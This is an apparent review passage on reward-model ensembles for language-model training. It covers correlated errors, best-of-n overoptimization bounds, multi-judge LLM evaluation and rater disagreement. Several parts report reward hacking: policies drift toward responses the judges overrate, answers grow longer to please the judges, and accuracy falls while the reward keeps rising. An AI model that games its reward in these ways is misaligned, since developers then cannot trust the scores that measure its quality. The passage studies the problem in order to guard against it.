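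Direct comparisons of the policies' responses were closer. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The standard reward model correctly predicted only 44.6% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than chance, so large gains over it mean little. The gold model was also trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to test.

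### What disagreement between models can reveal

Afrin and Shihab examine what the reward models' scores can show about their errors. They assume that a developer has put the scores on a common scale, and treat each score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies between responses. Averaging the scores keeps the part of the error that all the models share, and the models' disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores for one response, doesn't include that part.

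With five equally accurate models and no differences in their offsets, the two parts add up to one model's error variance:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left in the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 8% |

Among equally accurate reward models, those that agree most make the least reliable ensemble, because averaging their scores removes the least error. A developer who took their agreement as a sign of safety would therefore trust that ensemble most.

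We can't tell from the models' scores how large their shared error is. Suppose all five models score a list one point above a paragraph. The list may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and every model overrates the list by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so we need outside evidence about quality to tell which is true.

Afrin and Shihab then bound the damage from choosing the best of n responses. If the ensemble's error on each response has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

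√(2 · v · log n)

on average, apart from the prompt offset. With v = 1 and 64 responses, the bound is 2.9. Five models with correlation 0.6 reduce v to 0.68 and the bound to 2.4. Put differently, a developer could search about 450 responses with the ensemble before the bound returned to 2.9. An unlimited number of such models would raise this only to about 1,000.

The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that, given everything seen so far, the errors on each new response still average zero and their tails stay within the same limit. Policy training tends to break this condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

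Measuring the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, often a stronger model. Any noise in that model's scores then looks like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because their noise drops out of the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. Independent errors are hard to arrange, however. Two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

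In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average results stayed within the bounds in all 120 settings. The test on real models used five judges from three families to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Taking the mean of the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 problems, while taking the minimum and applying a variance penalty each did so for 10.8%. The best single judge, chosen in advance using other problems, did so for 7.5%. None of these three alternatives differed reliably from the mean. The five-judge mean beat the average single judge by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

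The test used a single task and a weak language model, which got only 3% of its attempts right. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use real data to certify a limit on the error, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble may also be a poor guide to which comparisons to collect next. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which choosing comparisons by this disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

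### Larger and more varied judges

The reward models in the ensemble experiments by Coste, Eisenstein, Fu and their co-authors had at most 3 billion parameters. Recent tests with larger models mostly concern language models prompted to act as judges, not reward models fitted to human comparisons, but they do show whether combining models from different companies solves the problem of shared errors.

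In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on scores from judges that followed a written rubric for each prompt. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, the policy scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the mean of the two judges' ratings. Averaging was therefore worse than using the better judge alone.

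The researchers then dropped responses on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, replacing each one's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt so that it had no effect on the policy. This removed about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347. Their best method, which also gives more weight to judges that are confident in their ratings, reached 0.364. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain over the best single judge was small, from 40.6% to 41.2%. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and also served as a judge in the confidence-weighted ensemble, so the grading may have favoured it.

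Dropping disagreements cannot remove a preference that the judges share, such as one for longer responses. Responses averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after separate training runs with each of four judges from three companies. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and slightly raised the score, so at least some of the extra length was unnecessary.

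*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined four language models from different families as evaluators, including the model being trained. The reward was the average log-probability they assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. This reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

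### When models agree and raters do not

Models trained on the same pooled labels all estimate the share of raters who choose each response, so comparing the models in an ensemble doesn't show where raters disagree. Suppose half the raters always choose the longer summary and half always choose the shorter one. After 1,000 comparisons, the fitted reward gap is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.06. Five models fitted to five separate samples of this size would all give the two summaries nearly equal rewards, even though every rater has a firm preference.

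The opposite can also happen. If raters would all choose the same response but have compared very few similar pairs, the models may disagree widely:

| | Raters would agree | Raters have firm, opposing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar comparisons | Models agree on a large gap | Models agree on a gap that reflects the pooled win rate |
| Few similar comparisons | Models may disagree | Models may disagree |

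More comparisons reduce disagreement between models but leave persistent disagreement between raters unchanged. However, inconsistent labels also make the fit less stable, and Coste and colleagues found much higher variance across models when 25% of the labels were wrong. High variance could therefore come from scarce data, recording errors or divided raters, and low variance doesn't rule out any of them.

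Cautious rules therefore do little to protect a minority of raters who are outvoted in the pooled labels. If 70% of raters always choose brief answers and 30% always choose detailed ones, every well-fitted model scores the brief answer about 0.85 higher, so the minimum across models does too. An ensemble can represent both groups only if its members learn different things, for example from separate groups of raters or, as with pairwise calibrated rewards, from the vote shares.
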